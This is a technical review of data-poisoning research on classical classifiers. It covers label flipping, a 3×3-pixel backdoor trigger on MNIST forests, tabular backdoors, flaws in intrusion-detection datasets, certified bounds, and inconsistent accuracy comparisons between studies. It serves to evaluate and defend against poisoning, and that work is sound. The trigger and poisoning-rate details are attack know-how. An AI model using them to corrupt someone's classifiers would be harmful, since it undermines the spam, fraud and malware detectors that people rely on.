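Forests that learn from a continuous stream of data may behave differently again. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested an adaptive random forest on IoT traffic, including a version with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data as a defence. In the label-flipping test, this version was 12.3% accurate before any poisoning and 5.8% accurate with every label flipped. Without the baseline, the 6.5-point drop could be mistaken for robustness. The adversarially trained forest started at 94.6% in the test with injected noise, so the defence used in the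 label-flipping test may have made the model inaccurate before any labels were flipped.

### Backdoors work on forests too

For their backdoor attack, Khan and Abusaqer put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to class 0. The method follows BadNets, a 2017 attack on neural networks. They then added the square to test images from other classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0. The table gives the results at the lowest poisoning rate, 5%, which is 400 images:

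| Classifier | Success, digits | Accuracy drop, digits | Success, clothes | Accuracy drop, clothes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | −0.05 | 96.7% | 0.65 |
| Linear SVM | 99.6% | 0.70 | 99.3% | 0.50 |
| Forest | 100% | −0.05 | 99.2% | 0.00 |

A negative drop means accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly. The attack succeeded in 96.7% to 100% of cases across all three poisoning rates. The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary images was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on clothes at a 20% poisoning rate.

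The random forest had the best clean baseline and resisted random label flips best, but the backdoor worked as well on it as on the other classifiers. Voting protects the forest from errors that differ from tree to tree. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so most trees learn the same wrong rule and voting does not correct the error.

A rough calculation shows why random feature selection doesn't prevent this. In scikit-learn, which Khan and Abusaqer used, each split in a random forest considers 28 of the 784 pixels by default. The chance that these include at least one of the nine trigger pixels is about 28%. The chance that this happens at least once in ten successive splits is about 96%. Splitting on a trigger pixel scores well because it separates the poisoned images, all labelled 0, from nearly everything else in one step.

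Linear classifiers learn the trigger just as easily. The corner is black in ordinary digits, so a large weight on those pixels hardly affects how those digits are classified. The researchers also scaled each pixel by how much it varied in the training set. With 5% of the images poisoned, each of the nine white trigger pixels ends up more than four standard deviations above its average. Some of the clothes extend into the corner, which may be why the attack on logistic regression worked slightly less well on the clothing images.

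The trigger was visible and always in the same place, and 5% was already enough for near-perfect success. The experiment doesn't show how few images an attacker needs, or whether a subtler trigger would work as well.

Backdoors also work on tabular data. *CatBack* (2025) tested a new attack on XGBoost and three neural networks designed for tables, and reports success rates close to 100% on several datasets, including forest cover types and credit-card records. Two older attacks did about equally well on those datasets. Earlier triggers changed only numerical features, sometimes to values above anything in the clean data, which a simple range check would catch. *CatBack* can also put its trigger in categorical features, such as a type of payment.

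*A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks*, a study of credit-card fraud, appears to contradict Khan and Abusaqer because it describes the forest as the most robust model under backdoor poisoning. Its evidence is that the forest's area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds fraud without raising false alarms, was 0.89 after poisoning. But a model can score highly on data without the trigger even if the backdoor works every time, and only the success rate on data with the trigger can rule that out.

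### Rates and repeated runs

Dunn and colleagues, Paracha and colleagues, and Khan and Abusaqer all state their poisoning rates, although the rate Paracha and colleagues give may be wrong. Wulnye and colleagues give no rate. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar say in their abstract that they varied the amount of poison, but they don't give the amounts there.

None of these studies reports how much its results vary between repeated random flips. Dunn and colleagues trained each model once at each level. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed, so their results are reproducible but cover only one selection of flipped labels. Neither Paracha and colleagues nor Wulnye and colleagues state how many runs they did. It is also unclear how Paracha and colleagues divided their data. Their 2024 paper gives 20% for testing where no separate test data existed, but Paracha's 2025 doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed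 Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, gives 25% for the same experiments.

Repeating the flips matters most for small differences and small datasets. It would probably not change the finding that logistic regression lost more than the forest on MNIST, where the gap was over six points. The ranking of logistic regression and the linear SVM is less certain, because it differed between the two image collections. In the master's thesis *Adversarial attacks against machine learning algorithms at training stage*, Yerlikaya (2023) ran label flips on the same six types of classifier as the 2022 study and concluded that the field was still far from a standard way to evaluate robustness.

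## The datasets and how they shape the damage

Most poisoning studies use the same few public datasets, and the choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 3% poison to several of these datasets in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The error of a linear SVM rose by about two percentage points on one dataset and by more than thirty on another.

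### What the datasets contain

The Enron spam corpus is a collection of real emails, which researchers represent by the words that occur in them. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, is represented the same way. For images, researchers often take two digits from MNIST, such as 1 and 7, because many attacks assume exactly two classes. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers that a pre-trained neural network computes from it. The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 30 measurements of the cell nuclei in each tumour sample. In malware tables, each row is a program and each column is one of its properties, and the number of columns ranges from 45 in BotDroid to more than half a million in Drebin.

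In the network datasets, each row is usually a flow, which summarizes one connection between two machines. UNSW-NB15 covers nine kinds of attack, CTU-13 contains botnet traffic from thirteen scenarios, and CIC-IDS-2017 covers five days of traffic on a test network. ToN_IoT, released in 2020, includes attacks such as scanning and ransomware.

The text and image figures below come from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). The breast cancer figures come from *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023), and the BotDroid and network data figures from Paracha and colleagues.

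| Dataset | Rows | Features | Largest class | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 33% | 93% (naive Bayes) |
| Breast cancer | 455 | 30 | 63% | 95% (average of several classifiers) |
| BotDroid | 1,367 | 45 | 55% | 97.5% (nearest neighbours) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 50% | 99% (SVM) |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,166 | 70% | 97% (SVM) |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 52% | 99% (SVM) |
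| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 50% | 88% (SVM) |
| UNSW-NB15 | 82,332 | 48 | 55% | 81.6% (nearest neighbours) |
| CTU-13 | 92,212 | 57 | 57% | 97.8% (nearest neighbours) |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 692,703 | 78 | 64% | 99.6% (nearest neighbours) |

The row counts for breast cancer, Dogfish, Enron, MNIST and IMDB cover only the training data. ToN_IoT is missing because it combines network traffic with sensor and system logs, and studies use different extracts. Naive Bayes scored 88.4% on the version that Dunn and colleagues used.

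Paracha and colleagues' largest dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, has about 500 times as many rows as their smallest, BotDroid. A 5% poisoning rate means 34,635 wrong labels in CIC-IDS-2017 and 68 in BotDroid. If 20% of the rows are used for testing, BotDroid has only about 273 test rows. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, the random choice of test rows gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on BotDroid and 0.06 points on CIC-IDS-2017.

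Data preparation matters too. On clean UNSW-NB15 data, Dunn and colleagues' forest scored 17 points more than Paracha and colleagues' nearest-neighbours classifier in the table. The type of classifier may explain part of the gap, but Paracha and colleagues also compressed their features. They list three importance scores for each dataset, which add up to about one, so their decision trees appear to have used only three combined features per dataset.

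### Faults in the network data

CIC-IDS-2017 has attracted the most criticism. Its creators used the program CICFlowMeter to turn captured packets into flows. Users later reported duplicated features and packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Other researchers repaired or rewrote the program and ran their versions on the original packets, producing the datasets Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) credits Engelen and colleagues with documenting the errors, and Lanvin and colleagues with showing that the errors substantially change reported detection performance.

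Labeling errors mean that the "clean" data are already partly poisoned. If 5% of the labels are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 10%, some flips correct earlier errors and 14% of the labels end up wrong. Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors, which can do more harm than scattered ones because they affect many flows of the same kind. If the test labels contain the same errors, reproducing them counts as correct.

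Duplicates can make random label flipping look harmless. If a flow occurs 50 times with the same label, flipping 10% of the labels leaves about 45 correct copies, so the correct label keeps a large majority. An attack that ranks examples by distance gives all 50 copies the same rank and may flip them together. Copies that land in both the training set and the test set also inflate the clean baseline, because a classifier can memorize them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* therefore removed exact duplicates from a corrected release, along with identical flows that had conflicting labels, since no classifier can get both labels right.

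*A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) lists duplicated features, miscalculated features and wrongly detected protocols among the feature errors. A duplicated feature counts twice in naive Bayes and in nearest-neighbour distances, so poison that changes it has too much influence. When features are miscalculated, the most harmful row an attacker can compute for an insertion attack may not correspond to any traffic they could send.

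*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the patched CICFlowMeter doesn't divide long connections as standard network monitors do. The tool has no active timeout, the rule that closes the record of a long connection after a fixed period and starts another. An attacker who keeps one connection busy for five hours would contribute ten rows with a 30-minute active timeout but might contribute only one without it, which would make the poisoning rate a tenth as high.

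Studies also use different parts of the data under the same name. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class distributions in published work on CIC-IDS-2017 and found that they differed and that some studies left out whole classes. Paracha and colleagues used 692,703 rows, 64% of them harmless. These rows match the original release's file for Wednesday alone, when nearly all the attacks were denial-of-service. In the cleaned five-day data from 2026, 84% of the flows are harmless.

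Only 6,933 of those 1.7 million cleaned flows are brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords. An attacker could relabel all of them as harmless by changing 0.4% of the labels, with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

*Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) explains that UNSW-NB15 does not have CICFlowMeter's faults because its creators extracted features with other tools, including Argus and Zeek. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) found no published criticism of ToN_IoT, though that may only mean that fewer people had examined it.

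Newer datasets can also have problems. Wulnye and colleagues report 1,048,575 rows for CICIoT2023, exactly the most an Excel sheet can hold below a header row, so spreadsheet software may have cut off the rest of the file. If the rows were ordered by time or attack type, the cut would have changed the mix of attacks.

### A lower baseline leaves less to lose

Some differences between datasets are purely arithmetical. At the poisoning level that Paracha and colleagues describe as 25%, nearest neighbours with *k* = 3 lost far less accuracy on UNSW-NB15 than on the other three datasets. But it was also wrong more often before the attack, and with two classes, reversing a wrong vote corrects it. If the clean baseline is *a* and poison reverses a share *e* of the votes, whether right or wrong, the accuracy drop is

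(2*a* − 1)*e*.

The last column of the table solves this for *e*:

| Dataset | Clean baseline | Accuracy drop | Votes reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BotDroid | 97.5% | 28.3 | 30% |
| CTU-13 | 97.8% | 25.8 | 27% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6% | 17.1 | 27% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6% | 26.1 | 26% |

The poison reversed about the same share of votes on every dataset, and BotDroid's slightly higher figure could be due to chance. UNSW-NB15 looks more resistant only because more of the reversals there corrected errors.

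Chang and colleagues make the related point that accuracy on difficult tasks soon approaches guessing and then has little further to fall. In their own tests on ten datasets, however, difficulty predicted little about how much accuracy fell at a 10% poisoning rate. ALFA, the label-flipping attack on SVMs, lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on Banknote, from a clean baseline of 100%, and by 10.4 points on Yeast, from 65.8%. On Ringnorm, it lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 97.8%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.9 points.

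The ranking of attacks also depended on the dataset. A gradient-based insertion attack caused a loss of at most 5.3 points on nine of the datasets but 15.1 on the tenth, CMC, where the classifiers had done barely better than always guessing the larger class. On the breast cancer data, random flips caused a loss of 2.5 points and ALFA caused a loss of 7.2.

### How much damage can get past an outlier filter

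Steinhardt and colleagues studied the largest possible damage, not just the damage from particular attacks. Their defender uses two filters to discard outliers, then trains a linear SVM. The sphere filter removes examples too far from the centre of their labelled class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. The attacker knows the filters and the clean training data, and can add any examples that pass.

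Let ε be the number of poison examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any classifier, one can calculate

average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of any example that passes the filter.

The SVM minimises its total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total can't be higher than this classifier's, whatever poison is added. The SVM's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed this classifier's total either, because no example has a negative loss. Since hinge loss is at least one for every misclassified example, that total is also an upper limit on the SVM's error rate on the clean data.

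Any classifier gives a valid upper limit on the damage, so the algorithm searches for one that gives a low limit. It repeatedly finds the allowed example with the largest loss and adjusts the classifier to lower the limit. The examples it finds form an attack, and the worst possible damage lies between that attack's damage and the limit. The limit is approximate for test data, because it depends on training and test loss being similar and on the filter removing no clean examples that matter.

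| Dataset | Centres used by the filter | Poison (ε) | Error before | Error after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the calculated upper limits were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, so no better attack could do much more harm under the same assumptions. On IMDB, adding 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones nearly doubled the error. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to IMDB's many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more features to manipulate but don't move the two classes further apart. Enron was also easier to attack than the image datasets.

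The first three rows make the defence look stronger than it would be in practice, because no real defender knows the true centres. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift a centre, which rotated the slab and let through points that the original filter would have rejected. The defence still worked on MNIST and Dogfish with up to 5% poison.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

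Suya and colleagues tried to explain such differences when there is no filter at all. They describe a dataset by three quantities, all measured along the direction *w* in which the clean classifier's score increases:

- **Separation** is the distance between the average values of *w*·*x* in the two classes.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of *w*·*x* within the classes. It is the square root of the average of the two variances, weighted by class size.
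- **Room** is the largest value of *w*·*x* that a poison example may have, minus the smallest.

Doubling *w* would double all three, so they compare datasets by separation divided by spread and separation divided by room. High values of both should mean resistance. The reasoning resembles the earlier bound. For an SVM, they prove that the error after the best possible attack can't exceed

*L* + ε × (1 + room),

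where *L* is the clean classifier's average loss. Well-separated, compact classes make *L* small, and a narrow range for the poison limits the second term.

Their exact result covers a simplified classifier with one feature. Suppose a spam filter receives one number per message, averaging −10 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam, with equal amounts of each. The attacker can insert values between −20 and 20. The score is this number plus a constant, so training mainly sets the boundary, which starts at −5. Training can also reverse the sign of the score, but it can't otherwise change the slope.

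With the hinge loss, a message pulls on the boundary if it is on the wrong side or within one unit of it, and all such messages pull equally hard. The attacker adds three messages for every 100 clean ones, all with the value 20 and the label "legitimate". These pull the boundary towards the spam until an equal number of spam messages pull it back. Half the clean mail is spam, so this takes 6% of the spam. If the standard deviation is 1, 6% of the spam lies below −1.55, so the boundary stops one unit below that, at −2.55. Only 0.5% of the spam lies below the boundary and is misclassified, which makes the overall error 0.3%.

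The same calculation for wider classes gives:

| Standard deviation | Separation ÷ spread | Clean error | Boundary shift | Error with 3% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0% | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.5 | 16.0% |

The error after the attack rises with the spread, but the increase caused by the attack doesn't. When the classes overlap heavily, the many clean messages near the boundary make it harder to move, and a small shift in the boundary corrects nearly as many errors as it causes.

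The range of values the attacker can insert matters because a wide enough range may let the attacker reverse the classifier. With a standard deviation of 1 and poison at 20, the poison adds about 0.7 to the average loss. A reversed filter, which labels low values spam and high values legitimate, would fit the poison, but its average loss on the clean mail would be 6, so training keeps the original direction. If the attacker could insert values of about 196, the reversed filter would have the lower total loss and would misclassify nearly every message.

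Real SVMs can also change the slope. In Suya and colleagues' simulations, extreme poison made the slope smaller and brought the scores of the two classes closer together. Damage then rose gradually as the allowed range grew, especially for widely spread classes.

### The explanation on real datasets

The main experiment used four strong attacks, which mostly did similar damage on any one dataset. The table gives the best result for a linear SVM with ε = 3%. Adult contains census data for predicting income, and "filtered Enron" is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary.

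| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

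Unlike the clean error, the two ratios separate the resistant datasets from the vulnerable ones. The 2012 attack on SVMs did far more damage with a single optimised image than the result for 1 and 7 shows, but much of that damage probably came from using only 100 training images. With the usual 13,007, 3% poison would be 390 images, and stronger attacks added only 2.4 points.

Three of the seven rows are MNIST pairs and two are versions of Enron, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated datasets would. Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated its ratios from the test examples that the clean classifier got right. On all test examples, Adult's separation divided by spread is 1.45, close to Enron's. They argue that the rise in error depends on examples that were classified correctly before poisoning. This is reasonable, but leaving out the misclassified examples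 removes the overlap between the classes from the measurement.

Dogfish's place in the middle is uncertain too. At 3% poison, the error was 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. The attacker could see the test set, and with so few images and so many features, the attack overfit to those test images.

MNIST may still be vulnerable to a much stronger attack than those in the table. For the digits 1 and 7, the best attack produced an error of 3.6%, while the calculated upper limit without a filter was 20.1%.

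### Later tests

Suya and colleagues test the explanation in their appendices by changing one dataset. When they allowed poison pixels ten times brighter than white, the rise in error for 1 and 7 grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. The clean data and the separation divided by spread stayed the same, so this is good evidence that room matters. Replacing images far from the boundary with copies of images near it increased the rise from 2.4 to 8.1 points, but this result is less clear because the change lowered both ratios.

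Sphere and slab filters narrowed the range available to poison points, but their benefit varied. With 10% poison on the digits 1 and 7, the filters cut the error added by poisoning from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0. With 3% poison on Enron, they cut it only from 31.9 points to 25.6, even though the ratio of class separation to poison range rose from 0.01 to 0.11. Enron's classes still overlapped as much as before, so narrowing the range didn't help much.

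Better features can improve both ratios, separation divided by spread and separation divided by room. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from different neural networks. The better networks made the classes more separable and the attacks less harmful, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. When the networks were trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations were weaker, at −0.66 for separation divided by spread and −0.90 for separation divided by room.

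The explanation works less well across different kinds of model. In a comparison of a small neural network on MNIST with a larger one on CIFAR-10, both ratios implied that the attack should have done less damage on CIFAR-10, but it raised the error by 13.7 points there and by 9.6 on MNIST.

Wulnye and colleagues' 2026 results fit the explanation loosely. Disguising malicious records as normal traffic did most of its harm on CICIoT2023. Logistic regression's clean accuracy was 83.9% on that dataset and 90.3% on N-BaIoT, another they used. The lower accuracy may mean that a linear boundary separates the classes less well on CICIoT2023, but they didn't measure separation or room.

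In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to change one chosen prediction. Across 15 datasets, the average ranged from about 1% of the training set for handwritten 0s and 4s to about 31% for loan applications. In one case, two flips were enough to make the classifier label a 0 as a 4. The digit results seem at first to contradict the idea that well-separated digits are hard to poison.

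But these are targeted attacks, and the method of counting also gives higher counts for difficult datasets. Gupta and colleagues require that, after the flips, a linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the best linear classifier gets a quarter of the training examples wrong before the attack, at least that many labels must be flipped just to make the training data fit. The 0s and 4s are easy to separate, so their count starts near zero. Even there, classifiers retrained on the flipped labels gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 17% of the targets.

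## Why the reported accuracy figures cannot be set side by side

In their 2024 paper on random label flips, Paracha and colleagues compare their own results with those of three earlier studies. Two are the studies by Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar and by Dunn and colleagues. The third, *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023), tested eight malware detectors. The comparison gives one accuracy per classifier, in percent:

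| Study | SVM | Forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | Perceptron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar | 69.33 | 68.16 | – | 74.08 | 56.83 | – |
| Aryal and colleagues | 78.58 | 96.54 | 96.54 | 87.41 | – | 75.16 |
| Dunn and colleagues | – | 79.22 | – | – | 73.11 | 76.91 |
| Paracha and colleagues | 48.50 | 77.02 | 62.50 | 64.56 | 47.50 | 71.20 |

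Tracing the numbers in the table to their sources shows that they don't all measure the same thing. The table also gives no datasets, poisoning rates or clean baselines, so a reader would conclude that decision trees withstood poisoning very well in one study and badly in another. Paracha's 2025 thesis reprints the table unchanged.

### Accuracy on the poisoned training data

Aryal and colleagues used 216,352 Windows programs, 140,849 of them malware, each described by 54 features. They trained on 85% of the files and tested on the rest. They randomly flipped first 10% and then 20% of the labels in each class, and reported accuracy on both the training data and the test data. Their row in the comparison exactly matches the training figures at 20% flips. It lists 96.54% for the decision tree, whose test accuracy at that rate was 40.26%.

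Training accuracy measures how well a model reproduces the labels it learned from, and here a fifth of those labels had been flipped. A classifier that labelled every file correctly would therefore score 80%. The tree scored 96.54%, so even if it matched every correct label, it must also have reproduced at least 82.7% of the flipped ones. Above 80%, a higher score in this column is a sign of more damage.

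The next table ranks all eight classifiers with 20% of labels flipped in three ways, with the rank in brackets. Stochastic gradient descent fits a linear classifier in many small steps.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 96.54 (1) | 40.26 (8) | 19.39 (7) |
| Forest | 96.54 (1) | 72.80 (5) | 10.85 (3) |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.41 (3) | 82.15 (1) | 15.27 (5) |
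| SVM | 78.58 (4) | 75.39 (4) | 16.64 (6) |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 78.56 (5) | 62.69 (6) | 10.29 (2) |
| Logistic regression | 78.38 (6) | 77.58 (2) | 14.75 (4) |
| Neural network | 77.60 (7) | 76.85 (3) | −4.92 (1) |
| Perceptron | 75.16 (8) | 49.37 (7) | 26.02 (8) |

The decision tree moves from joint first to last, and the neural network moves from seventh to first because its test accuracy was only 71.93% before the attack and rose afterwards. Aryal and colleagues seem to have been misled by the training figures too. After the 10% attack, they call the tree and the forest more robust than the other detectors, although the tree's test accuracy had just fallen from 59.65% to 51.92%. Later, judging by curves of true and false alarms, they list the forest, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and the neural network as robust, but not the tree.

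The accuracy figures without poisoning are also strange. The decision tree classified 59.65% of the test files correctly, while labelling every file as malware would have scored about 65%. Aryal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. That might explain the tree's result, but not that of stochastic gradient descent, which scored 93.41% on the training files and 72.98% on the test files. A linear classifier with 54 features can't memorise 184,000 programs, and logistic regression, which is also linear, lost less than one point between training and test. Something other than overfitting probably went wrong in the test, so even the reported drops in accuracy are doubtful.

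### What precision and recall reveal about the test labels

Precision and recall treat one class as positive. Aryal and colleagues write that the positive class is malware, but their results imply the opposite. Let *A* be the accuracy, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. For each positive example in the test set, there are 1 − *R* false negatives and *R*/*P* − *R* false positives on average. Together these are all the errors, so the share of positives in the test set is

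(1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

For logistic regression on clean data, accuracy is 0.9233, precision is 0.9224 and recall is 0.8536, which together imply that the positive class makes up 35% of the samples. Benign files make up 34.9% of the dataset, so the positive class must be the benign one.

The clean forest's recall of 54.12% is the share of harmless files it classified correctly, because harmless files were the positive class. It raised false alarms on the other 46%, but caught more than 99% of the malware. If malware had been the positive class, the same recall would mean that the forest missed nearly half of it. Dunn and colleagues make a similar slip when they define true positives as correctly classified legitimate traffic and then use them to calculate the share of attacks detected.

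A more serious problem is that the test set seems to have contained flipped labels, although the paper states that the attack left the test data alone. By the same formula, the printed results imply that positives made up 35% of the test set before the attack, 37.9% at the 10% level and 41.0% at the 20% level. Poisoning only the training data can't change that share, whereas flipping 10% and 20% of the test labels in each class would raise it to 37.9% and 40.9%. The results for all eight classifiers imply the same share at 10%, and those for seven do at 20%. The exception is logistic regression, whose recall of 76.78% looks like a misprint for 67.78%.

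As in the study by Dunn and colleagues, wrong test labels would lower scores even where the poison did no harm. If 20% of the test labels were wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% would score only 75.2%.

It is uncertain how many test labels were wrong in the malware study. If exactly 20% were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier should score about 80%, but nearest neighbours scored 82.15%. The training accuracy of logistic regression suggests a rate of about 17%, assuming that the poison didn't change its predictions. At that rate, the true test accuracy after the attack would be about 92% for logistic regression, 99% for nearest neighbours and 85% for the forest. Each is within two points of its clean baseline, so most of the apparent damage to these three would have come from scoring them against wrong labels. The decision tree and the perceptron would still have lost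 more than 20 points.

### The other three rows

The comparison table's figures for Dunn and colleagues do not match any in the text of their paper. The closest results are for UNSW-NB15 at a 20% flip rate, where the forest scored 78.8% and naive Bayes 72.8%, each within half a point of the table's figure. An average over both datasets and the three highest flip rates would be consistent with the table's figure for the forest, but it would give naive Bayes at most about 72.8%, and the table lists 73.11%.

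The model listed as a perceptron in that row is a neural network with two hidden layers of 15 units each. People call such networks multilayer perceptrons, but a plain perceptron can only separate classes with a straight boundary. Aryal and colleagues tested both kinds, and with 20% of the labels flipped, the two models' test accuracies differed by 27 points.

Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar used four datasets, two attacks and several amounts of poison, so the single accuracy that Paracha and colleagues give for each classifier is presumably an average, though they don't explain how they arrived at it. Paracha's thesis does name the datasets, and the "spam" one contains genuine and fake Instagram accounts instead of email. In a thesis on the same experiments, Yerlikaya judged robustness by how much each score changed, but the comparison table leaves out those changes. An accuracy of 56.83% for naive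 Bayes could mean a loss of about three points from a baseline of 60%, or about 38 points from a baseline of 95%.

The source of the last row is also unclear, even though it reports the paper's own results. Its figure for nearest neighbours, 64.56%, is closer to the 64.48% the paper gives elsewhere for UNSW-NB15 with *k* = 3 and 25% flips than to the average over all four datasets at that setting, which would be about 70%. But the paper's text gives the decision tree's accuracy on poisoned UNSW-NB15 as 42.74%, while the comparison lists 62.50%.

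The row also lists precision and F1 scores, which can be used to calculate recall and then the share of positives in the test set. If all six classifiers had been tested on the same data, this share would be the same for each. But it works out to 28% for the forest and 69% for naive Bayes, and neither class in any of the four datasets has a share that low or that high. The row probably combines different settings, or averages the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe.

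### What counts as 20% poison

Even a correctly copied accuracy needs a poisoning rate, and studies define the rate differently. Suppose a training set starts with 1,000 clean examples:

| Meaning of "20%" | Clean examples left | Poison | Share of the final set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one poison example for every five clean ones | 1,000 | 200 | 16.7% |
| Add poison until it makes up a fifth of the set | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
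| Replace a fifth of the clean examples | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Flip a fifth of the labels | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Demontis and colleagues added 125 poisoned digits to 500 clean ones and reported 20% poisoning, which is the poisoned share of the final set. Steinhardt and colleagues divided the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, which would give 25% for the same attack. A rate of *r* by the second count equals *r*/(1 + *r*) by the first. The two are nearly equal at 3%, so the difference matters mainly for large attacks.

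Unlike insertion, replacement and flipping also remove clean examples. If the training set starts with 1,000 clean examples and the attack uses 200 poisoned ones, insertion leaves five clean examples for each poisoned one, while replacement and flipping leave four.

The distribution of flips between the classes also matters. Aryal and colleagues flipped the same share of each class. If an attacker took the same number of flips from the benign files alone, which make up 34.9% of all files, the poisoning rate would still be 20%, but 57% of the benign files would be labeled "malware" (0.20/0.349). A detector could then learn to treat typical harmless programs as malware.

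### Random attacks under different labels

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and defences, separates random label flips from flips chosen by an attacker, which it notes can harm even learners trained to be robust. An average over both kinds hides this difference. In the study by Butt and colleagues, logistic regression had an accuracy of 87.0% after random flips and 54.9% after flips near the decision boundary, so the average would be 71%, far from both. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar also used both random and distance-based flips, so the single figures in their row may hide similar gaps.

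Labels for what an attacker knows, such as white-box and black-box, don't make the figures comparable. Paracha and colleagues describe the study by Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar as white-box and the one by Aryal's team as black-box, and give no label for the one by Dunn's team. But random flipping is the same attack whether or not the attacker knows the model, because it doesn't use that knowledge. If a study of the ten-message spam filter called a random flip a white-box attack, readers might mistake the decision tree's average loss of 33 points for its worst-case loss of 50.

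The term "black-box" can also make an attacker sound weaker than they are. Aryal and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows only a model's inputs and outputs, but their attacker changes the labels of a fifth of the owner's training files. In many companies, that would be harder than finding out what kind of classifier is in use.

### Fixed and retuned settings

Most classifiers have settings that the owner chooses before training, called hyperparameters. One of the most important controls regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In a linear classifier, the owner might add λ‖*w*‖² to the training loss, where a higher λ keeps the weights smaller. (The constant *C* in an SVM works the other way round, so a high *C* means weak regularisation.)

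A small example shows how λ can change the result of an attack. A spam filter scores each message as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and blocks it if the score is above zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, plus the penalty. The first feature is +1 in each of 50 spam messages and −1 in each of 50 legitimate ones. The second counts a rare word that none of these messages contain. An attacker inserts *m* messages labelled "spam" in which the first feature is zero and the rare word appears once. The solution is

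*w*₁ = 100/(100 + λ) and *w*₂ = *m*/(*m* + λ).

The attacker wants the filter to block a legitimate message that uses the rare word twice. Its score is −*w*₁ + 2*w*₂:

| λ | Score with 5 poison messages | Score with 10 poison messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | +0.96 (blocked) | +0.98 (blocked) |
| 10 | −0.24 (delivered) | +0.09 (blocked) |
| 20 | −0.43 (delivered) | −0.17 (delivered) |

The penalty barely affects *w*₁, which is based on 100 messages, but it shrinks *w*₂, which is based only on the poison. If the owner keeps λ at 0.1, five messages are enough for the attack. An owner who has a few trusted messages of this kind can try several values of λ and pick one that delivers them. When the attacker doubles the poison, the owner needs a higher λ.

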